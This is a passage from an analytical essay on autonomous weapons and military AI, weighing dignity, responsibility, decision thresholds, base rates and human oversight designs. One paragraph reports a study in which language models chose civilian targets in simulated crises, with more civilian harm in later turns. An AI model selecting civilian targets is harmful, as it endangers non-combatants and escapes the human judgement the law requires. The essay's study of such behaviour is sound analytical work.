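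The complaint about data has a different problem. A shell kills people without any check on who they are, and it would be strange if a weapon became more degrading because it first checked whether the person was a fighter. Campaigners can answer that sorting people is an insult in itself, on top of the killing, but that doesn't settle whether the insult outweighs the benefit to the people spared. Defenders of the technology emphasize that benefit. The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026), an opinion column against the weapons, quotes a co-founder of the arms company Anduril asking where the "moral high ground" is in a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank.

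Human attackers do not always see their target as a person either, as the soldiers' answers in the US Army's Iraq survey suggest. A defender of the dignity argument would say that a soldier who fails to respect someone, unlike a machine, could have respected them. That is true, but it does little for the person being targeted.

The people at risk might also prefer the safer machine. Sparrow discusses a version of this reply, the claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the more destructive operations of the Pakistani army. He answers that such consent is worth little when people are told they will face one danger or the other. He is right that their preference cannot justify the attack, but it still bears on how to carry out an attack that will happen anyway. People who must face one of two dangers have strong grounds to object if an army picks the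 deadlier one for the sake of their dignity.

In the earlier checkpoint example, if the only choice were between the soldiers and the machine, keeping the soldiers in charge would mean wrongly firing on 20 more civilian vehicles in every 10,000. The Washington Examiner's columnist is willing to accept a military disadvantage for a principle, and compares autonomous weapons with the bombing of Dresden and Hiroshima, which achieved a military goal by means that nobody should use. But refusing to bomb Dresden would have spared civilians, whereas refusing to use a safer machine would kill some. A person can consistently hold the principle despite those deaths, as some people refuse to torture a prisoner even to save lives, but they should acknowledge the deaths, which the comparison with Dresden obscures.

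People also disagree about whether conscience should be part of a soldier's job. Semafor mentions a philosopher who argued in 2022 that robots would save young men and women from bearing "the moral burden" of wars. Owuamanam would count that as a loss, because bearing the burden is how people come to understand the harm a killing does.

### Who answers for a death that nobody chose

In 2018 states at the UN talks agreed on a possible guiding principle that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Some philosophers fear that autonomous weapons would leave a "responsibility gap". Suppose the gun at the checkpoint fires on a family's van. The programmers never intended it, the officer could not have foreseen it, and punishing the gun would make no sense. On this view it is wrong to use a weapon that can kill someone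 unlawfully without anybody being answerable.

This argument applies only if the machine makes some errors, since a perfect machine would cause no such deaths. Even a few errors are enough. The machine that wrongly fires on 20 vehicles does better than the soldiers, but the relatives of the dead will still want to know who is to blame.

The usual reply is that the commander can answer for deploying the weapon. Armed forces have a doctrine of command responsibility, which The Cove traces to Articles 86 and 87 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Commanders must prevent and suppress breaches by those under their command. They are responsible if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take the feasible steps to stop or punish it. This doctrine fits a gun awkwardly because a gun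 cannot commit a crime, and the commander's responsibility for her own choice of weapon, place and time fits much better.

How well this closes the gap depends on why the van was hit. If the officer knew that market day would fill the road by four o'clock, she is at fault. If the manufacturer knew that the software confused vans with trucks at dusk and didn't say so, the manufacturer is mainly at fault. If everyone took proper care and could not have foreseen the error, nobody is to blame, although the state may owe compensation. Likewise, when a careful soldier shoots a driver whose brakes have failed, nobody may be to blame. Sparrow, who helped to develop the idea of a responsibility gap, now concedes that it is controversial and probably depends on a richer kind of machine autonomy than some weapons in development will have.

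Deaths for which nobody is to blame could still become more common with machines, because machines spread the decision across many people who each see little of it. The commander in The Cove's ninety-second case "neither built nor reviewed" the recommendation. A partner country supplies the model, analysts the commander has never met assembled the picture of the target over sixteen hours, and the legal adviser has thirty seconds to speak. It would be unfair to blame this commander for a hidden flaw in the model, but if nobody is blamed, the critics are right that machines can leave no one responsible for a death.

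The gap can be narrowed without a ban. Kendall's strict liability would narrow it in some cases. The Cove suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each before authorising the strike. Investigators could then examine what the commander had been told. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, since using one is like firing blind. Under such a rule, a person who switched on a weapon without knowing how it behaves would be at fault. A machine with unexplained workings would fail this test even if its record were excellent. Nobody can fully explain how a sergeant recognises a threat either, so the test may seem harsh, but an investigator can at least question the sergeant.

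### What each argument would forbid

The four arguments come apart when applied to particular attacks. In the first three cases below, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks the target.

| Argument | An incoming missile | A tank with its crew | The truck and its driver | A person approves a machine's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, as the ICRC reads it | Permits | Permits if the user can judge every possible strike beforehand | Permits only in the rarest conditions | Permits if the person really judges |
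| The ICRC's proposed treaty rules | Permit | Permit, within limits | Forbid | Do not apply |
| Respect | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Dignity: no machine may decide to take a life | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Dignity: nobody may reduce people to data | Permits | Arguably permits | Forbids if the weapon profiles the driver | Forbids if the recommendation rests on profiling a person |
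| Responsibility | Permits with an accountable commander | Permits with an accountable commander | Permits with an accountable commander | Permits with an accountable commander |

None of these arguments is an objection to a machine that shoots down a missile. The arguments from respect and from the broader form of dignity rule out handing any decision to kill to a machine, however good it is. The ICRC's argument from existing law rules out handing over the legal judgement, but not the selection of each target. In practice, then, it requires a commander who can foresee what the weapon will do and answer for it, as the responsibility argument does.

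Campaigners discuss the case of the tank least. The ICRC's proposed rules would allow a machine to destroy one, because the target profile represents a vehicle, yet the three or four people inside would die without anyone having chosen them. In a joint appeal in August 2026, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Spoljaric, drew the moral red line at "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". If the wrong lies in matching a person to a profile, attacking the tank does not cross that line. If it lies in a machine taking a life, as Guterres's July speech suggests, the ban has to cover crewed tanks, warships and aircraft, the targets Sparrow thinks machines could identify best.

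Israel's Lavender system scores people from data and recommends them as targets, and an officer decides whether to approve. This meets the demand that a person decide, at least on paper, but the scoring is still digital dehumanisation as Stop Killer Robots defines it. Campaigners who accept this definition therefore have to oppose some systems in which a human makes every final decision.

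## The view that decisions should be divided by task and setting

Under a third view, machines would decide in some settings, or carry out some steps of an attack, and people would do the rest. People who start from opposite principles already agree about some attacks, and this view builds on that agreement. None of the arguments for human decisions rules out a machine that shoots down an incoming missile, and Arkin, who made the fullest case for machines, would keep them out of counterinsurgency. It is hard to define the boundary between what machines may do and what people must do, and to maintain it during a war.

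### A firefight in Khowst

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from experience for dividing decisions by task and setting. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force, in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, the platoon had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and hit two Rangers, one with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

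Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but would use it only to inform the decision. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there are few other objects a sensor could confuse with the target. Ramos thinks no amount of data or computing power would let AI replace a person in close ground combat, where the enemy hides among civilians. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or laying a bomb. In Ramos's view, soldiers infer intent from context and social cues, whereas software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

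The firefight supports only part of this argument. It is better evidence for dividing an attack by task than for keeping machines' decisions out of a whole setting. The decision was wrong even though every source agreed, which can happen when sources share an error, but the case doesn't show that a machine would have done worse. A machine given the same three reports would probably have fired too, but one given the live position of every Ranger could have blocked the shot. Checking a line of fire against the positions of friendly troops is a narrow task, and software may do it better than an exhausted platoon leader, even in close combat.

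Examples like the crouching child are also weak evidence that more data cannot help. A soldier judges the child by visible cues, such as the hands, any tools and who else is nearby, and software could in principle learn from the same cues. Ramos's observation that enemies deliberately camouflage themselves is a better reason for caution. Enemies can study what the software recognises and change their behaviour, so its training examples go out of date.

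### An empty sky can still mislead

In April 1994, US fighter pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters didn't know. The airspace was structured and had few aircraft in it. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), by a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, uses the case to argue that decisions should be divided between people and machines by how uncertain the situation is, not how cluttered. Under this division, machines can attack fixed, mapped targets that people have chosen in advance, but should not attack moving or unexpected targets until the machines prove significantly better than people in similar circumstances.

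Drawing the boundary at fixed targets leaves an awkward case, because a fixed building is easier to hit but somebody still has to choose the right one. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but faulty maps and a poor review had produced the wrong coordinates.

Automated warning systems can also fail at narrow, structured tasks. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. The airliner that the Vincennes shot down in 1988 was flying over water, but like the Black Hawks, it looked enough like an enemy aircraft to be mistaken for one. The number of innocent things that resemble a target therefore matters more than the amount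 of empty space around it.

### Judging each mission separately

The ethicist Nathan Wood would divide decisions more finely than Ramos. His article *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), in Texas National Security Review, argues that the duty of distinction regulates attacks, not weapons, so the same weapon can be lawful on one mission and unlawful on another. The journal's podcast episode on the article, *The Principle of Distinction in the Autonomous Age* (2026), presents this as a reason to drop catch-all terms and look at specific systems. A commander should ask what a system does reliably, what it does badly, and whether it is "predictable enough" for the mission.

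In a war between regular armies, recognising a tank usually settles whether it is a lawful target. Some anti-tank weapons confuse armoured vehicles with construction or farm machinery, which makes them risky near a building site but not where there is no such machinery. Wood points out that the law requires surrendering soldiers to express their intention clearly, so the machine has to recognise raised hands and abandoned weapons but does not have to infer unexpressed intentions.

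Irregular wars are harder because fighters look like civilians. Wood would have machines treat each person as a civilian until that person takes part in the fighting, for instance by aiming a weapon at friendly troops. A cautious program would also spare lookouts, people who phone in targets for mortars and people laying bombs, unless the evidence was conclusive. This rule would protect Ramos's crouching child. It would also let the truck through the checkpoint, because a driver with hidden explosives shows no weapon, so soldiers would still have to judge the truck.

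Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilian staff inside. Suppose destroying it is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the commander must not use the bomb when the drone is available, unless there is a pressing military reason to save the drone for another mission. Ramos's boundary would exclude the drone because the drone selects people at close range in a city.

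If the bomb is the only alternative to the drone, Wood has the stronger argument, because the bomb would kill more civilians. The conclusion might not hold if the alternative were a raid by soldiers, or an attack at night after the staff have gone home. It also requires the commander to know the drone's error rate in such a building. And the drone would single out a cleaner and shoot her, whereas the bomb would kill her incidentally. Wood replies that the commander aims both weapons at the command centre, knowing that civilians will die either way. This is a good answer about the commander's intention, but a weaker one to the rule that attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, because a drone that shoots people holding mops does not follow that rule.

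### A controller that adjusts the human checks

Armies could also divide the steps of each attack between people and software. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff describe a controller designed at the US Army War College that sets how closely people check the software's work on each target. They expect a large war to present thousands of targets a day. Software could find that many in satellite images within seconds, but the detections would then have to wait for analysts to review them.

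The controller uses fuzzy logic, a method that lets a value belong partly to two categories. A confidence of 80 per cent might count as 85 per cent "high" and 15 per cent "moderate". This avoids a fixed cut-off at which a tiny change in the score would switch a human check on or off. The controller works as follows:

1. Software examines the sensor data and gives each detection a confidence score.
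2. The commander sets a dial to show how much risk is acceptable. The designers expect a low setting in a crowded city and a higher one on open ground, or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops.
3. The controller rates both values as low, moderate or high, with overlaps.
4. Nine rules, one for each combination, state how much human involvement is needed. Low confidence and low risk tolerance call for the maximum, and high confidence and high tolerance for the minimum.
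5. The controller averages the rules that apply and assigns the target a level of oversight.

The design can take more inputs, such as confidence in the choice of weapon and the estimated danger to civilians and friendly troops. In the designers' two-input example, the AI's confidence is 66, which counts as half moderate and half high. The commander's risk tolerance is 33, which counts as half low and half moderate. Four rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the table, minimum involvement scores 0, moderate 0.5 and maximum 1. The values for the last three rules are plausible assumptions.

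| AI's confidence | Risk tolerance | Weight | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| High | Moderate | 0.25 | 0 |
| Moderate | Low | 0.25 | 1 |
| High | Low | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The weighted average is 0.5, so this target gets moderate oversight. A result below 0.25 would mean minimum oversight, and one above 0.75 would mean maximum. Changing the values in the last three rules would not change the answer, provided that lower confidence or lower risk tolerance never reduces human involvement, because the average would still be between 0.25 and 0.75.

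Under maximum oversight, a person must verify the software's output at each stage before the target advances to the next. Under moderate oversight, the software proceeds by itself, and a person inspects the result only if the software's confidence or its estimate of the risk to civilians and friendly troops fails to meet a strict threshold. Under minimum oversight, the software finds and tracks the target, selects a weapon and checks for danger to others without human review. At all three levels, an officer makes the final decision to attack, applying the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance.

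Lowrance and colleagues present a design and leave experiments to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the controller saves time or prevents mistakes. The design also leaves the hardest judgements, such as whose side a truck is on and whether anyone may attack it, to the last officer. Under minimum oversight, that officer may be the first person to look at the target.

The dial also combines risks that a commander may want to set separately. Officers whose troops are about to be overrun might accept more danger to their own side but no more danger to the families in the next street, and they cannot specify that with one setting. Time is also a problem. If five officers review 1,000 targets at two minutes each, they need 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours. Lowrance and colleagues would authorise more officers and send targets to less busy units. Without enough officers, targets would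 queue at the last human check instead of with the analysts, and the officers there would be under pressure to hurry.

Another suggestion is that a later version of the system could learn when to involve people, with rewards and penalties based on whether people had to correct its past decisions. This would work only if people checked carefully, because officers who approved everything would teach the system to ask for fewer checks.

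### A simulated proportionality assessment

In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulate a system that adjusts its own authority during a task. In their invented scenario, a cyberattack will shut down a coastal city's air defences for 60 minutes so that aircraft can get through. It could also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. A human operator and an AI system have an hour to judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

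The model tracks six quantities, including the operator's expertise, their trust in the AI and the AI's authority. Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values. Trust begins at 0.40, shared awareness of the situation at 0.25, and uncertainty about the surroundings is 0.35. The rate at which the AI's authority changes is:

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start this comes to 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the AI gains authority. Uncertainty is meant to hold back the AI's authority, but here it only cancels out the effect of shared awareness. For about 30 minutes, both sides learn and the AI's authority rises. Trust then collapses faster than the controls can gradually reduce that authority, and the AI loses it abruptly. The score that weighs military advantage against civilian harm is positive for only 44 per cent of the hour, about 26 minutes, and Maathuis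 and Cools conclude that the planners would have to delay, redesign or abandon the strike.

This result depends heavily on the model's design. In the model, military advantage depends partly on the AI's authority, so the attack loses value when a person takes over, even though disabling the air defences would help the aircraft just as much whoever was in control. The printed equations also have puzzling signs. One subtracts what appears to be the quality of the AI's explanations from trust, so better explanations would make the operator trust the AI less. Another reduces the operator's workload when more of the work is manual. If the simulation used these equations as printed, they may have contributed to the collapse.

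A simulation with assumed values can show what follows from the assumptions. This one can reveal that a safeguard is too weak, or that two safeguards interfere with each other, before anyone relies on them. Maathuis and Cools wrote the AI's loss of authority under uncertainty into the equations, yet they count it as a success. Researchers would have to measure people at work to find out whether real staff lose trust at the simulated speed, or reach better judgements with such a system.

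### Keeping the boundary in place

A setting can change during an attack, for example if an autonomous weapon starts tracking a warship on the open ocean and follows it into a harbour full of ferries. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, written for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) answers that people control such weapons through the decisions they make before launch. Deveraux proposes that trained staff complete a checklist of restrictions for each mission, including the types of target and the situations in which the weapon may attack. Investigators would examine unintended engagements, and the lessons would go to everyone who builds or uses the weapon.

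For the warship, a time limit and a boundary outside the harbour would probably be enough. The gun at the checkpoint is harder to restrict because the market later fills the road that was empty at noon. The officer would have to switch the gun on for only minutes at a time or have someone watch the road, and either precaution would use some of the labour the gun was supposed to save.

Dividing work by the machine's confidence fails when that confidence does not match how often the machine is right. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that software trained on summer images of exposed targets is likely to make mistakes with half-hidden targets in winter. If it made them with high confidence, the controller would remove human checks where they were most needed. The designers would retrain the software on new images and have analysts spot-check the raw data. Spot-checking is also the only way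 to find targets the software missed. Neither measure catches an unfamiliar mistake the first time it happens, so catching it depends largely on the final officer.

That officer may not be an independent check. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that software that flags a building as a possible military objective already shapes the decision, because people tend to question its output less. The objection applies to Ramos's division too, since a machine that only informs a soldier can still influence his decision. Officers could look at the images before seeing the machine's label, which would make their judgement more independent but take longer.

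Armies at war are trying to save time. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) considers much of the ethical anxiety about military AI misplaced, but still warns that the urgency to keep pace may lead armed forces to field systems before understanding the systems' limits. The pressure is strong in ground combat, where Ramos most wants people to decide. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline*, Ukrainian frontline units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and full drone autonomy is the country's ultimate goal. But the armed ground robots that held Ukrainian positions for 45 days in late 2025 were remotely controlled, so soldiers still made the decisions while staying out of danger.

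Official boundaries are also changing. CSIS reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year. Those reviews could tighten or loosen the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a firmer limit, a minimum decision time that Congress would set by law for autonomous lethal engagements. A minimum long enough for careful thought about the truck would be too long for an incoming missile, so Congress would have to set different limits for different settings and define those settings in terms a commander could apply during a battle.

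## What "better qualified" can mean and how to measure it

Kendall, Arkin and Wood each use a different measure. Kendall would let machines decide once they do a better job than people, Arkin hoped machines would break the law less often, and Wood would choose the drone over the bomb because it kills fewer civilians. A single count of mistakes isn't enough, because a gun that never fires never harms a civilian but is useless. A comparison between the soldiers at the checkpoint and a machine would need to cover nine things.

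| Criterion | What to measure | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful engagements | The share of civilians and civilian objects that the decision-maker attacks | Never firing brings it to zero |
| Missed targets | The share of lawful targets that the decision-maker fails to recognise | Firing at everything brings it to zero |
| Calibration | Whether 90 per cent of the judgements with 90 per cent confidence are right, and so on | Giving every vehicle the same average probability can be perfectly calibrated and tells nobody which one to stop |
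| Speed | The time from first sight to decision | A fast decision has little value if the target was going nowhere |
| Consistency | How often the same evidence leads to the same decision | A consistent decision-maker repeats its mistakes |
| Worst-case harm | The most civilians that one decision, or a run of linked decisions, could kill | A short trial may never include the worst case |
| Behaviour in unfamiliar conditions | How far accuracy falls with new terrain, weather, vehicles or enemy tricks | Testers can try only the surprises they think of |
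| Ability to give reasons | Whether someone else can trace the decision to evidence and check it | A fluent explanation may not describe what caused the decision |
| Readiness to hold fire | How often the decision-maker waits, asks or breaks off when the evidence is poor | Waiting costs lives if the truck is a bomb |

A system with a low average error rate can still have a terrible worst case. Suppose each of 100 checkpoints has a 1 per cent chance per day of wrongly firing on someone. If a different crew runs each checkpoint and their mistakes are independent, there will be about one wrongful engagement a day, and almost never more than five. Now suppose copies of one program run all 100, and the program fails only in an unusual haze that covers the region one day in a hundred. It makes no mistakes on the other days, but on the hazy day every checkpoint wrongly fires on someone. The average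 is still one wrongful engagement a day, but all hundred could happen before anyone switched the program off.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) recorded both average and maximum harm when language models chose targets in 90 simulated crises. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, all now well behind the best models. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini chose 0.90. Across the models, the average civilian casualty value of the strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a shorter test would have made them look more restrained. Drinkall compared the models only with each other, so the results don't show whether human officers would have done better.

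Readiness to hold fire is harder to score. In *War and Technology*, the ethicist Shannon French retells the story of Michael Campbell, a US Marine colonel in Somalia in 1992 who was ordered to destroy three enemy tanks near a poor civilian community. As his unit came into range, the turrets turned towards it. His superiors on the radio and the troops around him shouted for him to fire, but he refused. Then children climbed out of the hatches. The enemy had abandoned the tanks overnight, and the children had been playing in them. A machine could have recognised the tanks perfectly and still killed the children. But people retell this story because waiting turned out well, and a fair measure would also count cases in which officers waited and lost their crews.

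### How sure is sure enough

French discusses an imagined application that labels three men a kilometre from a soldier as 59 per cent likely to be hostile. She objects to the label, and would rather the software reported the men's location, activity and appearance and left the conclusion to the soldier. Even if the figure is well calibrated, he can't decide whether to attack from it alone, because the decision also depends on how bad a mistake would be.

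Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *B* the gain from attacking a lawful target, and *H* the harm from a wrongful engagement. The expected value of attacking is then:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *B*). If a wrongful engagement is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. If the two are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and 59 per cent would be enough.

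The gain includes any harm the target would have done if left alone, so *B* is larger for a truck bomb heading towards a bus than for a parked supply truck. If *B* is four times as large and *H* stays the same, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 19/23, or about 0.83. The gain is smaller if the attack might fail. If the attack has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the target, and destroying it has a 50 per cent chance of achieving the commander's aim, *B* falls to 0.4 of its original value and the threshold rises to about 0.98.

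The rule compares attacking with doing nothing, but the soldiers can often wait. Suppose *p* is 0.96, *B* is 1 and *H* is 19. Attacking now has an expected value of 0.96 − 0.04 × 19 = 0.20, so the rule permits it. If waiting a minute would establish what the truck is without causing any harm, the soldiers could then attack only if it was lawful, and the expected value would be 0.96. Waiting would still be better unless a lawful target had more than about a 79 per cent chance of escaping in that minute. Passing the threshold is therefore not enough to justify an attack when a second look is feasible.

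Sensors and trials can improve the estimate of *p* and help predict how many people a strike would kill, but they can't show how many civilian deaths a destroyed rocket launcher is worth. People have to decide that, and two armies with the same software and data may well choose different thresholds.

Some armed forces already set related numbers. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may approve a strike without asking a higher authority. Dorsey objects that a fixed number encourages commanders to treat proportionality as arithmetic, when the law requires them to weigh each case. The objection is a good one, but any program that fires at some level of confidence has a ratio of *H* to *B* built into it, whether or not its designers stated or deliberately chose one.

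Official standards of certainty also vary. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) lists "reasonable certainty" from a rules card for US troops in Iraq, "near certainty" for US counterterrorism strikes, and "substantial doubt" from a British manual. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* argues that near certainty may be a legal requirement, not just a policy choice, in some settings, such as strikes far from a recognised war zone.

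Articles of War rejects a single threshold for all attacks and argues that the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. A larger *B* has the same effect in the formula. But the formula alone would allow an attack on something that was probably civilian if the possible gain were large enough. If *B* is three times *H*, for example, the threshold is 0.25. The US manual says commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, which in effect sets a minimum for *p* however valuable the target is.

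Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, also express the legal judgement in formulae, but they warn against using these as mechanical calculations and decline to name a threshold. That advice is workable for a commander but not for a programmer, who has to give the software either a number or a rule that produces one.

### A thousand vehicles

In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles pass along a road, and 20 of them are military. A person watching them finds 16 of the 20 and wrongly marks 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles as military. A machine finds 19 and wrongly marks 1 per cent. The table also shows what happens if the army uses the machine on ten times as many scenes with the same mix of traffic.

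| | Person, 1,000 vehicles | Machine, 1,000 vehicles | Machine, 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Military vehicles found | 16 | 19 | 190 |
| Military vehicles missed | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles wrongly marked | About 20 | About 10 | About 98 |
| Share of marks that are right | 45% | 66% | 66% |

The machine does better on both counts over the same 1,000 vehicles, so no choice of *H* and *B* could make the person the better of the two. Yet a third of the vehicles it marks as military are civilian. It misjudges only 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, but there are 49 civilian vehicles for every military one. If *H* is 19 times *B*, neither the person's marks nor the machine's come close to the 95 per cent needed for an attack, so even the machine is not good enough to fire on its own marks.

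Wider use makes this worse. Suppose the army attacked everything that the person or the machine marked, and that each correct attack counts as a gain of 1 and each wrongful one as a loss of 19. The person's total would be about −356. The machine's would be about −167 on the same road, but about −1,670 on ten times as many vehicles. The army would then do nearly five times as much net harm with the machine as with the person, even though the machine makes half as many mistakes per vehicle.

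Armies use faster tools to find more targets. According to the Centre for Military Studies' *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, Israel's Gospel system, which recommends buildings and other fixed targets, can produce 200 targets in 10 days, 20 times the rate of a team of 25 to 30 analysts, who would need 200 days. Even if Gospel's error rate were half that of the analysts, it would produce ten times as many wrong recommendations a day. Officers must approve each target, but they would have 20 times as many to check.

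The base rate, the share of lawful targets among everything the observer looks at, matters as much as the machine's accuracy. If half of the 1,000 vehicles were military, as they might be near a front line that civilians had fled, about 99 per cent of the same machine's marks would be right. If only two were military, about 16 per cent of its marks would be right. At least one vehicle in six would have to be military for 95 per cent of its marks to be right. This supports Arkin's decision to keep such machines out of counterinsurgency. It also makes a percentage from a trial little help in judging how far to trust a mark unless the testers also report the mix of vehicles.

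"Better" could therefore mean fewer mistakes per vehicle, fewer mistakes per target found, or fewer civilians in danger over a whole campaign. The machine that assesses 10,000 vehicles does better than the person on the first two measures and much worse on the third. A commander can avoid the conflict between these measures by using the machine only where a person would have looked anyway, but that gives up much of the reason for buying it.

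### The human baseline

The result also depends on which human performance the machine has to beat. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in a task with no military content. Its 153 participants answered questions about 960 pictures under four conditions. They were right 66.9 per cent of the time when they saw a picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81 per cent of the time when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. On the same questions, 13 of 20 AI models beat the people who had 80 milliseconds, but only 6 beat the people who had unlimited time.

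The same researchers reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind. About half gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for the people. A claim that a model is "superhuman" may therefore depend on an unreported detail. The human baseline also depends on tools, such as whether a soldier can zoom in or has a high-power scope. People did badly on questions about small details in large pictures, and Kang and colleagues suspect that the details were too small to see on a fixed screen.

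At the checkpoint, the fair comparison is with what the commander would otherwise do. If the machine would replace a tired night crew, that crew is the right baseline when no rested crew is available, but if the army could fix the problem with shorter shifts, the baseline should be a rested crew. Likewise, if the army could give the soldiers thermal cameras, the baseline should include them, because comparing a machine that has a thermal camera with soldiers who have only their eyes mostly tests the camera. The best operator is a fair baseline if that operator would be on duty, or if the government, like Kendall, wants a margin for error.

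Time is the hardest condition to match, because a robot at the barrier can safely wait when soldiers can't. If testers give the machine two minutes and the soldiers nine seconds, the machine may do better only because it had more time. Testers can check this by adding a remote operator who gets the same pictures and the same two minutes. If the operator does as well as the machine, the advantage came from the extra time, not the software.

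Trials that compare an AI system with people should report who the people were and the conditions they worked under. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. A targeting trial would also need to state how long the people had been awake, what they could see, how much time they had, and whether they believed they were in danger.

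Records from real wars are a poor substitute because even basic figures are disputed. Just Security describes an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. They found that one strike in five killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, which implies an official rate below one in 150. If one in 50 of a machine's strikes killed civilians, its rate would be about three times the official rate for human-directed strikes but a tenth of the rate the journalists found. Neither count is an exact measure of wrongful engagements, since some of the dead were near a lawful target. But many seem to have died because flawed or outdated intelligence confused civilians with fighters.

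The legal scholar Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, doubts that a comparison can mean much without such statistics. Bo also argues that human and machine errors are hard to separate, because people label the training data, choose the indicators and approve the results. If a system counts frequent changes of phone number as a sign of being a fighter, a person made that assumption. This is a strong objection to comparing "the human" with "the machine", but an army can still compare one complete arrangement of people and software with another, and those are the options a commander has.

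### The reasonable commander

A court judging an attack would start from what the attacker could reasonably have expected, rather than from error rates. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. Its judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), tests proportionality by whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this the reasonable commander test. Half of the victims in one of the shellings were soldiers, but the judges still found that the expected civilian harm had been excessive.

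The judgement of who or what the target is must also be reasonable. Corn (2024) explains in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that a wrong decision is a violation only if it was unreasonable. Conversely, a commander who launches an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm commits a war crime even if, by luck, nobody dies.

An error rate therefore can't show how often a decision-maker acts lawfully. Suppose one soldier fires on a truck that didn't stop for the sign, a flare or two warning shots, and its brakes turn out to have failed. Another soldier, bored, fires on a passing van that happens to be full of explosives. A trial that scored only outcomes would count the careful soldier's decision as an error and the reckless soldier's as correct. Wood thinks critics of autonomous weapons make a related mistake when they treat distinction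 as a test of how reliably a weapon recognises civilians, because the rule forbids making civilians the object of an attack.

Error rates still matter legally because they are part of the information available to the commander. If she knows that a third of the machine's marks on this road are wrong, she can't reasonably fire on a mark alone when a second look is feasible. The Centre for Military Studies goes further, arguing that a commander must stop using a decision-support system as soon as there is reasonable doubt about its reliability, even if her superiors have ordered its use. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* applies the same principle to intelligence from human sources and other services. Commanders who attack from a distance usually have to rely on such intelligence, but they remain responsible for assessing its reliability.

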